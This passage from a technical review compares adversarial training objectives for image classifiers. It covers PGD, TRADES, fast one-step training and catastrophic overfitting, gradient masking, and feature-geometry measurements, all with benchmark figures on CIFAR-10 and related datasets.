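Halving the weight raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness on both networks, as expected from the algebra. TRADES at β = 1 nearly matched the half-and-half loss on the ResNet-18 but was five points more robust on the wider network. The same β can therefore give quite different balances between clean accuracy and robustness in different networks or under different training settings.

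Networks trained with different objectives also tend to fail on the same images. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained four ResNet-18 networks, one each with PGD, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT, and attacked them with 10-step PGD. Consistency-AT trains a network to make similar predictions on attacked copies of two augmented versions of an image, such as different crops. For more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed. If networks with about 53% robust accuracy failed independently, this would happen for only about 13% of the images. Perturbations that fooled one network usually fooled the others too. Whether a network resists an attack on an image thus seems to depend much more on the image than on which of these objectives was used to train the network.

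### What extra and generated data changed

Extra data has raised robust accuracy much more than changing the loss usually does. In Raghunathan and colleagues' self-training experiments above, the unlabelled images helped PGD training more than TRADES and roughly halved the gap between them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues credit the most impressive recent advances to extra data and generative models. They estimate that without these, the best robust accuracy has risen by only about one percentage point a year since 2018, and clean accuracy is typically still more than ten points lower than with ordinary training.

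A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, can generate millions of new training images like those in CIFAR-10. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) used such images to train a very large network with the TRADES loss and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255. The original TRADES network scored 53.08% at almost the same limit. Both networks used the same type of loss, so the difference of more than 17 points must come mostly from the data, the network's size and the rest of the training recipe.

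Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) built on this work by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of data. They used these formulas to train a network that reached about 74% robust accuracy. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some of the perturbations had changed what the picture appeared to show. For those images, at least, the attacker changes the correct answer, as in the model problems above.

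Both results led the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench when they appeared. The leaderboard ranks finished networks, which differ in data, architecture, training time and loss. A high rank for a TRADES-trained network shows that the loss works at large scale, but PGD training might work equally well at that scale. To isolate the effect of the loss, someone would have to train the same large network on the same generated images with each objective, and tune weight decay separately for each and β for TRADES.

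### Recent methods that claim to ease the trade-off

Papers on the trade-off often rank methods by the average of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. Changing β alone can raise this average. In the sweep above, it rose by 0.9 points when β went from 1 to 3, which is more than many recent gains.

PGD training with weight averaging is a stronger baseline than plain PGD training. It keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the final network. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists 83.50% clean and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for plain PGD training. The architectures differ slightly, but the gain of about three points in AutoAttack accuracy is larger than any matched difference between PGD training and TRADES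 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

Wang and Liu observe that an attack changes the logits less on images where it fools a PGD-trained network than on images where it fails. They conclude that training has learned the fooled images too well and that the decision boundary is in the wrong place. A simpler explanation is that an image near the boundary needs only a small change to be misclassified. If the true class's logit leads by 1, reducing that lead by 1.5 causes an error, while an image with a lead of 6 is still classified correctly after a reduction of 3.

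Their method, RPAT, takes the point halfway between the clean and the attacked image. It then penalises any difference between the change in the logits over the first half of the path and the change over the second half. This encourages the logits to change linearly, much as local linearity regularisation does for the loss. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Objective | Clean / AutoAttack | With the RPAT term |
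|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.20% / 48.00% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 80.02% / 47.47% |
| MART | 77.93% / 46.70% | 75.44% / 47.03% |

The term clearly helped PGD training, which then beat plain TRADES on both measures. Adding it to TRADES did not make any network more robust to the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, but it did improve robustness on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and Liu also added it to ReBAT, a strong method from 2023 that already averages weights. On a WRN-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%, so nearly all of the gain was in clean accuracy.

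*Robust Alignment* uses smaller perturbations on the fragile images described earlier and adds a consistency term. For this term, the training program makes two augmented copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The network is trained to make its prediction on the blend match the same blend of its clean predictions. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method beat PGD training by 2.7 points under 10-step PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. Over Consistency-AT, a closer baseline, it gained 0.27 points of clean accuracy and 0.22 of AutoAttack accuracy, both within the reported spread between runs. The paper's headline figure of +0.46% for AutoAttack is the same 0.22-point gain expressed as a relative improvement.

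A version built on ReBAT did better, reaching 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT itself. The gains of 0.7 and 0.9 points are small, but moving along a fixed trade-off curve wouldn't improve both accuracies at once. However, the comparison table doesn't show variation between runs, and some of its figures come from earlier papers.

Generalist++ keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss but trains two copies of the network, one on clean images and the other on PGD examples. A third set of weights is a running average of the two copies. After epoch 75, Generalist++ copies this average back into both at regular intervals to keep them from drifting too far apart.

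On CIFAR-10, the averaged network reached 91.03% clean and 52.91% AutoAttack accuracy with a WRN-32-10. These results are 3.7 and 6.8 points above the PGD baseline in *Generalist++*, but that baseline is weak. *Robust Alignment* reports 50.96% robust accuracy for plain PGD training on a smaller network, and Wang and Liu's table lists 52.65% for weight averaging alone on a slightly larger one. Compared with weight averaging alone, the averaged network leads by only 0.3 points in robust accuracy but by 3.4 points in clean accuracy.

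Other baselines in the same study also raise doubts. It lists SCORE with a ResNet-18 at 32.70% under AutoAttack, whereas the original SCORE paper reported over 49%. It includes TRADES only at β = 1, which favours clean accuracy, so Generalist++ can't be compared with TRADES at other trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the gains over PGD training were smaller, at 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Each accuracy was measured on 5,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Generalist++ probably improves clean accuracy, but the evidence that it improves robustness is much weaker.

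A more radical proposal, DUCAT, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, adds a dummy class for each real class. Training steers clean images mainly towards the real class and attacked images mainly towards its dummy. The classifier converts a prediction of "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the network no longer has to give both kinds of image the same internal label. Under AutoAttack, a leading defence of this type had a robust accuracy of 58.61% on CIFAR-10, far above the usual figures for networks trained without extra data.

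Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that this figure was an illusion. AutoAttack tries to push any other class above the true one, and the easiest class to raise is the dummy partner. Suppose an attack gives "cat" a logit of 2, "dummy cat" 5 and "dog" 3. The true class has lost its lead, but the final answer is still "cat". If the network has K real classes and class y has its partner at position y + K, a real error requires

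$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})\ <\ \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

DAWA lowers the logits of the true class and its paired dummy class together, with more weight on whichever is larger. It cut the measured robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%. In another test, on PGD training combined with DUCAT, robust accuracy was 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under a 1,000-step version of DAWA. Plain PGD training keeps about 47% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, so adding the dummy classes appears to have made the network considerably less robust than PGD training alone.

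## Stress tests: objectives that look robust only to their own attack

A network can do well against the attack it trained on and still have no robustness to a stronger one. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error under attack on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they used FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, for both training and testing. Perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network, also with a single step, gave a similar error of 19.6% when transferred to the FGSM-trained one.

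### FGSM training under many-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues ran the harder test, PGD, on CIFAR-10. Their FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, while their PGD-trained network scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would therefore have rated the FGSM-trained network 39 points higher. Mądry and colleagues did find one-step training reasonable for small ε.

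Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already seen one-step training fail on ImageNet. Their training attack took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely. At ε = 8/255 the accuracies were:

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
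| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Against many-step attacks, adversarial training helped by about one point in one case and hurt by three points in the other. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on many-step examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that a benefit might require much larger networks.

### Label leaking

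When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of attacked ones. A successful attack can't raise accuracy, so something in the perturbation was making the images easier to classify.

FGSM can cause label leaking, where a network reads the correct label from the perturbation instead of the image. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, and its single step always transforms the image in the same simple way, so the network can learn to recognise the pattern it produces for "cat". Training and testing with the least-likely-class attack, which never uses the true label, removed the effect. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack. The effect also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their output is harder to predict.

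They then found label leaking in Goodfellow's MNIST classifier too. At ε = 0.3, 79 of the 10,000 test images had leaked labels, meaning that the network classified the attacked image correctly only if the attack had used the true label. These were too few to hide the errors FGSM caused, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended attacks that don't use the true label. One of their suggestions was to maximise the cross-entropy between the clean and the perturbed prediction, as the TRADES attack does.

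### Catastrophic overfitting, step by step

Label leaking explains how attacked images can become easier than clean ones, but not why PGD succeeds so completely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This is catastrophic overfitting, and it can happen within a single epoch, whereas robust overfitting is gradual. It develops as follows:

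1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear within the allowed set. FGSM lands close to the maximum, so training on its examples lowers the worst-case loss. In this phase of the run, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.
2. The weight update depends only on the loss at the end of the full-size step. The network can reduce that loss by becoming robust along the whole path, or by bending the loss surface so that the loss rises and then falls again before the step ends.
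3. Once the surface bends, FGSM follows the gradient at the clean image and jumps over the peak. It returns an easy example with a low loss.
4. Training on easy examples makes the dip deeper, and nothing in the objective penalises the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and finds it.

Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.2 + 12t(1 − t), where t = 1 is the full FGSM step. At t = 1 the loss is 0.2, the same as on the clean image. A PGD attack with steps a quarter of that size reaches a loss of 2.45 after one step and 3.2 after two. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.30 always means a wrong answer, so PGD makes the network misclassify the image even though FGSM does not increase the loss.

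In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM steps of different sizes to attack a network that had collapsed during training at ε = 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step size of 2/255 but was unexpectedly higher at 6/255.

The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in one with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that one filter can be enough to make the loss highly non-linear near an image.

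### The random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave catastrophic overfitting its name and proposed a cheap way to avoid it. Their version of FGSM training begins at a random point in the allowed set, takes one signed step of size α and clips the result back to ε. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
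|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD training, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

One-step training needs two passes through the network per batch, one for the attack and one for the weight update. Training with 7-step PGD needs eight, or four times as many, which roughly matches the measured times of 25 and 105 seconds per epoch. PGD training also ran for 40 epochs instead of 30.

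Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That is true when the comparison is with the network published by Mądry and colleagues, which scored 45.8% under a weaker attack. But when Wong and colleagues trained a network with PGD and the same modern speed-ups, it was 4.6 points more robust than their best FGSM network.

The robustness from one-step training is real, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues used exact verification on small networks to prove a robust accuracy of 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training at ε = 0.1. The proof doesn't depend on any attack, so gradient masking can't inflate these figures. The method was too slow for ε = 0.3 or for larger datasets.

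### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples must cover the whole allowed set. Plain FGSM doesn't do this, because it changes each value by exactly ε or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the suggestion by moving every final perturbation in PGD training to a corner of the allowed set, so that the network trained only on full-size changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so covering the interior isn't necessary when the search for perturbations is good.

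Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter. For a step α = aε, they calculate its root mean square size per pixel value as

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{-\tfrac{a^3}{6}+\tfrac{a^2}{2}+\tfrac13}$$

At the recommended α = 10/255, a is 1.25 and the size is 0.89ε, or about 7/255. A shorter step stays in a region where the linear approximation is more accurate. At a = 2, the setting of 16/255 that collapsed in the table above, the formula gives exactly ε, so there is no benefit. With early stopping, plain FGSM training without a random start and with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a full 8/255 step.

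If the random start mainly shortens the step, one-step training should still fail once ε is large enough. The random start raised the largest ε at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Even with early stopping, one-step training with a random start reached only 22.24% robust accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 30.65% for 10-step PGD training.

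Longer training can also bring the collapse back. In one comparison, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the key is recovering from collapse. In its experiments, plain FGSM training collapsed several times but ended up robust when training switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. Training with a random start but without these PGD batches collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

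### Gradient alignment and stronger noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the bend in the loss surface directly. It compares the input gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big),\qquad \eta\ \text{uniform in}\ [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d$$

The cosine between the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear within the allowed set and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly orthogonal. During FGSM training, it drops sharply when the collapse occurs. Adding a penalty that keeps the cosine high prevented the collapse even at large ε, which no other fast method in the comparison did, and brought robustness close to that of 10-step PGD training.

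The penalty slows training because the weight update has to differentiate through input gradients. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the logits instead, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then found they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the image. Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed a similar method, N-FGSM, in the same year. It uses stronger noise than the ordinary random start and doesn't clip the result back to ε.

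These methods are hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter perturbations prevent collapse, because adding unclipped noise to a full step makes the perturbation longer. Perhaps noise works because it varies where the step ends, so the network can't learn a dip at one fixed distance. Kurakin and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2016: their networks became robust only to the ε used in training, so they drew a new ε at random for each image. The experiment with corner perturbations suggests that this variation matters mainly when the search is poor.

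Other remedies distinguish between kinds of adversarial examples. In 2024, Runqi Lin and colleagues added a penalty aimed at abnormal adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the clean image and become more common when training collapses. The same year, Kun Tong and colleagues proposed taxonomy-driven training, which classifies adversarial examples and adapts the loss and the starting perturbation.

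### SORA: choosing the step from the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues adjust the size of the step to the shape of the loss. If the loss is quadratic along the attack direction p = sign(g), the ideal step can be worked out from two gradients, g where the step starts and g′ where it ends:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

Strictly, α₀ is the size of the step between the two gradients, but SORA fixes it at 0.02. In the example above, the slope is 12 at the start of the full step and −12 at the end, so the ratio is −1 and the formula gives half a step, which is where the peak is. If the slope hasn't changed, the formula has no finite answer and SORA uses its maximum step of 2ε.

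The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already computes nearly all of it. SORA applies a running average to the next batch, on the assumption that the curvature changes slowly and affects all images alike. Improving the current attack would need another pass. SORA also draws a separate step between zero and α* for each pixel value.

The angle between the same two gradients gives early warning of a collapse. In one FGSM run, the angle began to change at about batch 3,775, but the FGSM and PGD accuracies did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825.

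Teymourian and colleagues compared the methods at ε = 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, and on 100 classes of ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy:

| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| Lin's penalty on abnormal examples | 81.43% / 1.89% | 48.26% / 17.18% |
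| SORA | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |

SORA used the same settings throughout, while the competing methods used the best settings from earlier work. Those settings mostly come from more familiar datasets, which may explain part of the gap on PathMNIST. But Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. The curvature estimate matters on PathMNIST, since removing the adaptive step cut SORA's accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23% under 10-step PGD. It hardly matters on CIFAR-10, because SORA used the maximum step in all but a few early batches.

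On PathMNIST, SORA's accuracy was about 45% under 10-step PGD but 35.54% under AutoAttack. This gap of about ten points is twice the gap for PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The dataset may be the reason, but SORA networks could also still have some gradient masking.

One-step training now comes close to PGD training on standard benchmarks but does not match it. In what is still the best direct comparison here, Wong and colleagues found a gap of 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The gap grows with ε unless a method such as GradAlign controls the curvature. Even Teymourian and colleagues treat 10-step PGD training and TRADES as upper bounds for fast methods. Rankings among the fast methods are less certain because published results differ in architecture, training schedule and data. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by comparing more than twenty of them with identical networks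 and settings, and no extra data.

### How adversarial logit pairing failed

Using more attack steps in training doesn't always prevent this kind of failure. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018 and reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack designed to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. Later that year, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye ran PGD for many more steps in the same threat model, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They found that the loss surface around the images was bumpy, so a short attack could get stuck before it found an input that fooled the model.

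Several choices in the objective made this easier. Unlike PGD training, logit pairing also uses the loss on clean images, which a network can reduce without becoming robust. The ImageNet version also trained on attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, which are weaker than attacks that aim for any wrong class.

Another weakness of the pairing term is that it rewards the network for giving the same logits to the clean image and the input the attack found, regardless of its outputs elsewhere in the allowed set. If the loss surface is bumpy enough to stop the attack early, the two inputs give similar logits and the penalty is small. PGD training also uses only the inputs its attack finds, but it has no extra term that rewards this similarity. Marius Mosbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2018 paper *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*.

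TRADES also compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, and it keeps the clean loss. Unlike in logit pairing, the attack maximises the same divergence that training penalises, but the penalty is still too small if the attack misses the worst perturbation.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

The search in TRADES sometimes fails too. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3 and changed only the random seed. Two of the runs came out like this:

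| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Strongest gradient-based part of AutoAttack | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| Full AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is more accurate than the regular one on clean images and under PGD-10, but only half as accurate under AutoAttack. Most researchers choose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, which favours this gradient-masked network.

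Square Attack exposes the problem because it uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it. On the regular network, it was about as strong as PGD-10 and weaker than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. On the unstable network, it was stronger than all of them, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list as a warning sign.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

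| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A high learning rate also makes masking more likely. With β = 3 and batches of 128, no run was unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, but all ten were at 0.05. Having more classes also raises the risk. With β = 1 and batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. Lowering the learning rate during training, as most published recipes do, didn't prevent instability at β = 1. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

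To find the cause, Li and colleagues looked at the epoch in which masking began. The weight gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches, while that of the clean loss stayed steady. At times the network also classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, much as in label leaking. They conclude that the network had overfitted to the TRADES attack. The accuracy reversal alone wouldn't prove this, because the TRADES attack can end at an input that is easier to classify, as in the worked example. But the reversals coincided with a sharp rise in a separate measure of how badly the attack had converged:

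$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1-(x'-x)^{\top}g$$

where g is the input gradient of the label's cross-entropy at the attack's final point x′. This estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set, judging by the gradient there. It is zero if the attack has already reached the corner that the gradient points to.

Their fix checks this measure after each epoch. If it exceeds a threshold, the training program does not save the current checkpoint and adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise is meant to provoke an unusually large weight update, because some runs had recovered by themselves after one. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as the 20.09% of regular runs. This adds little computation because validation already runs the attack. However, the measure is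 also zero when the gradient vanishes, so it would miss masking caused by very large logits.

Li and colleagues advise against fully trusting TRADES as a baseline for problems with more than two classes without their fix. That seems too strict for comparisons that report AutoAttack, and for the usual β = 6, where only one of their 30 CIFAR-100 runs at a learning rate of 0.1 was unstable. But their findings are a good reason to doubt results at small β that were evaluated only with PGD. These include the β sweep by Zhang and colleagues, which went down to β = 0.1 and used only PGD-20. If some of the low-β runs had masked gradients, their true robust accuracy would be lower than reported, and raising β would improve robustness more than the sweep suggests.

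## Measurements on the trained networks

Networks trained with PGD and TRADES usually score within about a percentage point of each other under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when researchers match the conditions. They still differ in how their features cluster and in what an image turns into under an attack with no size limit. Only a few studies have measured such properties for several objectives side by side. Others compare one kind of adversarial training, usually PGD training, with ordinary training, so their results can't show whether an effect depends on the choice of adversarial objective.

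### What large perturbations look like

When an attack can change an image without limit, the result often resembles the attack's target class if the classifier is robust, but usually looks like noise if the network is an ordinary one. Helland and VanHoudnos suspected that two parts of training are enough to cause this resemblance: a label loss, which places the decision boundary, and a penalty that makes the output change slowly around the data.

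The eight networks are pre-activation ResNet-18s, each trained on CIFAR-10 for 15 epochs from the same initial weights. The training attacks used perturbations of at most 8/255.

| Training | Settings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy on clean images |
| Defensive distillation | Softmax temperature of 100 for both teacher and student |
| Gradient penalty | ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, weight 64ε |
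| Fisher penalty | Frobenius version, β = 1 |
| FGSM training | Random start, early stopping |
| PGD training | 7 steps |
| TRADES | 7 steps, β = 6 |
| TRADES, extreme | 7 steps, β = 10,000 |

Defensive distillation divides a teacher network's logits by a temperature, which flattens its predictions, and trains a second network to imitate them. Researchers already knew that it fails as a defence, but it smooths the network's output without using an attack during training. The gradient penalty had nominally 64 times the weight that the first-order expansion gives for PGD training. Training with this penalty is therefore not just PGD training with an attack that takes less computation, and the heavy weight may help explain the network's low clean accuracy.

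To measure robustness, Helland and VanHoudnos ran 50-step PGD with up to ten restarts, at perturbation limits from 0 to 50/255. The network trained with TRADES at β = 6 was the most robust, closely followed by the PGD-trained network and then the FGSM-trained one. The ordinary and distilled networks had the highest clean accuracy, but their accuracy fell to zero under small perturbations.

Each picture began as random noise and moved 2,048 steps of size 2/255 towards a chosen class, with no limit on the total change. The ordinary network's images mostly still looked like noise, although a viewer who knew the target could make out a bird or a boat. Distillation gave somewhat clearer patterns. The gradient penalty produced parts of objects, such as car tyres, antler-like shapes and a mast above water. The Fisher penalty produced scattered versions of these. FGSM and PGD training produced recognisable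 examples of the target classes, including a striking dog, deer and truck.

The TRADES images were less recognisable than those from FGSM or PGD training, even though TRADES gave the most robust network. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that separating the label loss from the smoothness penalty makes the result depend on a careful choice of β. A more specific possible reason, based on the algebra, is that the label directly affects the gradient at the perturbed image in FGSM and PGD training but not in TRADES.

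At β = 10,000 the network predicted "ship" for every image. With ten balanced classes, a network that always gives every class equal probability has a clean loss of 2.30. At this β, a divergence of just 0.00023 adds as much to the training loss, so a network gains almost nothing by telling images apart. The perturbations for this network were meaningless, which supports the claim that smoothness alone doesn't make them recognisable.

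These results come from one network per method and a short training run. Helland and VanHoudnos also judged the images by eye and describe the evidence as qualitative. A panel of viewers who didn't know which network produced which image could test the ranking of TRADES. The two-ingredient account is also a matter of degree, since the distilled network, whose boundary was not placed adversarially, still gave clearer images than the ordinary one.

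Recognisable perturbations can reveal training data. Attacks towards the "horse" class often produced a horse with a rider, and about 20% of the horses in the CIFAR-10 training set have riders. Someone with access to the weights could learn this without seeing any training images.

### Neural collapse

The way features cluster provides a more quantitative comparison. If ordinary training continues long after the training error reaches zero, the features in the layer before the output settle into a simple arrangement called neural collapse. Images of the same class shrink towards a single point, their class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible, like the corners of a regular simplex (the generalisation of a triangle and a tetrahedron). For C classes, the cosine between any two is

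$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

which gives 120 degrees for three classes and 96.4 degrees for ten. The weights of the last layer line up with the class means, and the network in effect picks the nearest one.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured this for ordinary training, PGD training and TRADES with β = 6. They trained a VGG network, an older design without shortcut connections, and a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 400 epochs, three times each. Their main results are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

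| Training | Features of clean training images | Features of attacked training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Tight clusters in a simplex | No simplex when grouped by true class |
| PGD training | Tight clusters in a simplex | The same simplex, with looser clusters |
| TRADES | No simplex | No simplex |

In the ordinary network, an attack moves an image's features from the simplex corner of its own class to near the corner of another. Su and colleagues point out that the attack only lowers the probability of the true class, so it could have left the features between corners. When they aimed each attack at a chosen class, the new class means kept nearly equal angles but had unequal lengths. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the simplex, so the direction of the perturbation matters more than its size.

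With PGD training, the class means keep their arrangement under attack. The clean and perturbed means of each class point in the same direction, and a classifier that picks the nearest class mean also resists perturbations computed on the network.

With TRADES, both parts of the loss approached zero, but the measures of how far the features were from neural collapse stayed roughly ten times as large as with PGD training. Robust classification therefore doesn't require neural collapse, and networks trained with different objectives can fit the training data equally well but arrange its features quite differently.

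Su and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible cause is the KL term, whose gradients oppose confident predictions on clean inputs. Collapse develops as predictions become more confident and push an already small loss towards zero, and the TRADES penalty limits that rise in confidence. Repeating the experiment at several values of β would test this explanation, since a smaller β should allow more collapse.

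Most people would not use these networks, however, because 400 epochs is far into robust overfitting. The collapse also doesn't carry over to test images, and PGD training makes this worse. The difference between the objectives is therefore in how they fit training data, and it may have little to do with accuracy on new images.

In ordinary networks, a nearest-mean classifier built on features from the early layers kept about 40% accuracy on images that fooled the whole network. But the attack targeted the network's final output, so a new attack on the early-layer classifier might well defeat it.

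### Memorising random labels

A large network can memorise a training set even when every label is replaced with a random one. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether it can also do so when the training images are adversarially perturbed. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a 10-step attack at ε = 8/255, and set β = 6 for TRADES. With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, clean and attacked. With random labels, TRADES still reached almost 100% on both, but PGD training failed to converge.

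PGD training and TRADES differed in the same way on other datasets and architectures and under other threat models. Changing the number of attack steps, the optimiser, the perturbation limit or the architecture didn't enable PGD training to fit the random labels. The network has enough capacity to fit them, since TRADES does so with the same architecture.

The difference comes from the start of training, as a two-class example shows. An untrained network gives every image a score near zero, so both objectives begin at about ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose the network begins to memorise an image by giving its assigned label a score of 0.1, but an attack can still reverse this to −0.1:

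| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PGD loss | 0.693 | 0.744 |
| TRADES, clean loss | 0.693 | 0.644 |
| TRADES, 6 × KL | 0 | 0.030 |
| TRADES, total | 0.693 | 0.674 |

The change raises the PGD loss, so training undoes it. The same change lowers the TRADES loss because, while the score is small, the clean loss falls in proportion to the score and the KL term grows only with its square. A network trained with TRADES can therefore memorise the clean images first and become robust on them afterwards.

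Dong and colleagues' measurements fit this account. During about the first 25 epochs of TRADES training on random labels, clean accuracy began to rise while robust accuracy did not, and the gradient of the KL term with respect to the weights was much smaller than that of the clean loss. They then split the PGD loss into the clean loss and the increase caused by the attack, as in the algebra above. The gradient of this increase was relatively large from the start of PGD training.

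Their own explanation is that PGD training has unstable gradients. Let J be the PGD loss on an image and L the clean loss, and suppose that the weight gradient of L changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input. For two settings of the weights, they prove

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

The last term appears because the worst perturbation may differ between the two weight settings, and each can lie up to ε from the clean image. The term doesn't shrink as the weights get closer, so a tiny weight update can change the gradient abruptly when the attack jumps to another maximum. This is the same problem of near-ties that undermines the use of Danskin's theorem. An upper bound can't show that such jumps happen, but Dong and colleagues also moved the weights a short way in a random direction and measured how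 the gradients changed. The PGD gradient changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed more smoothly.

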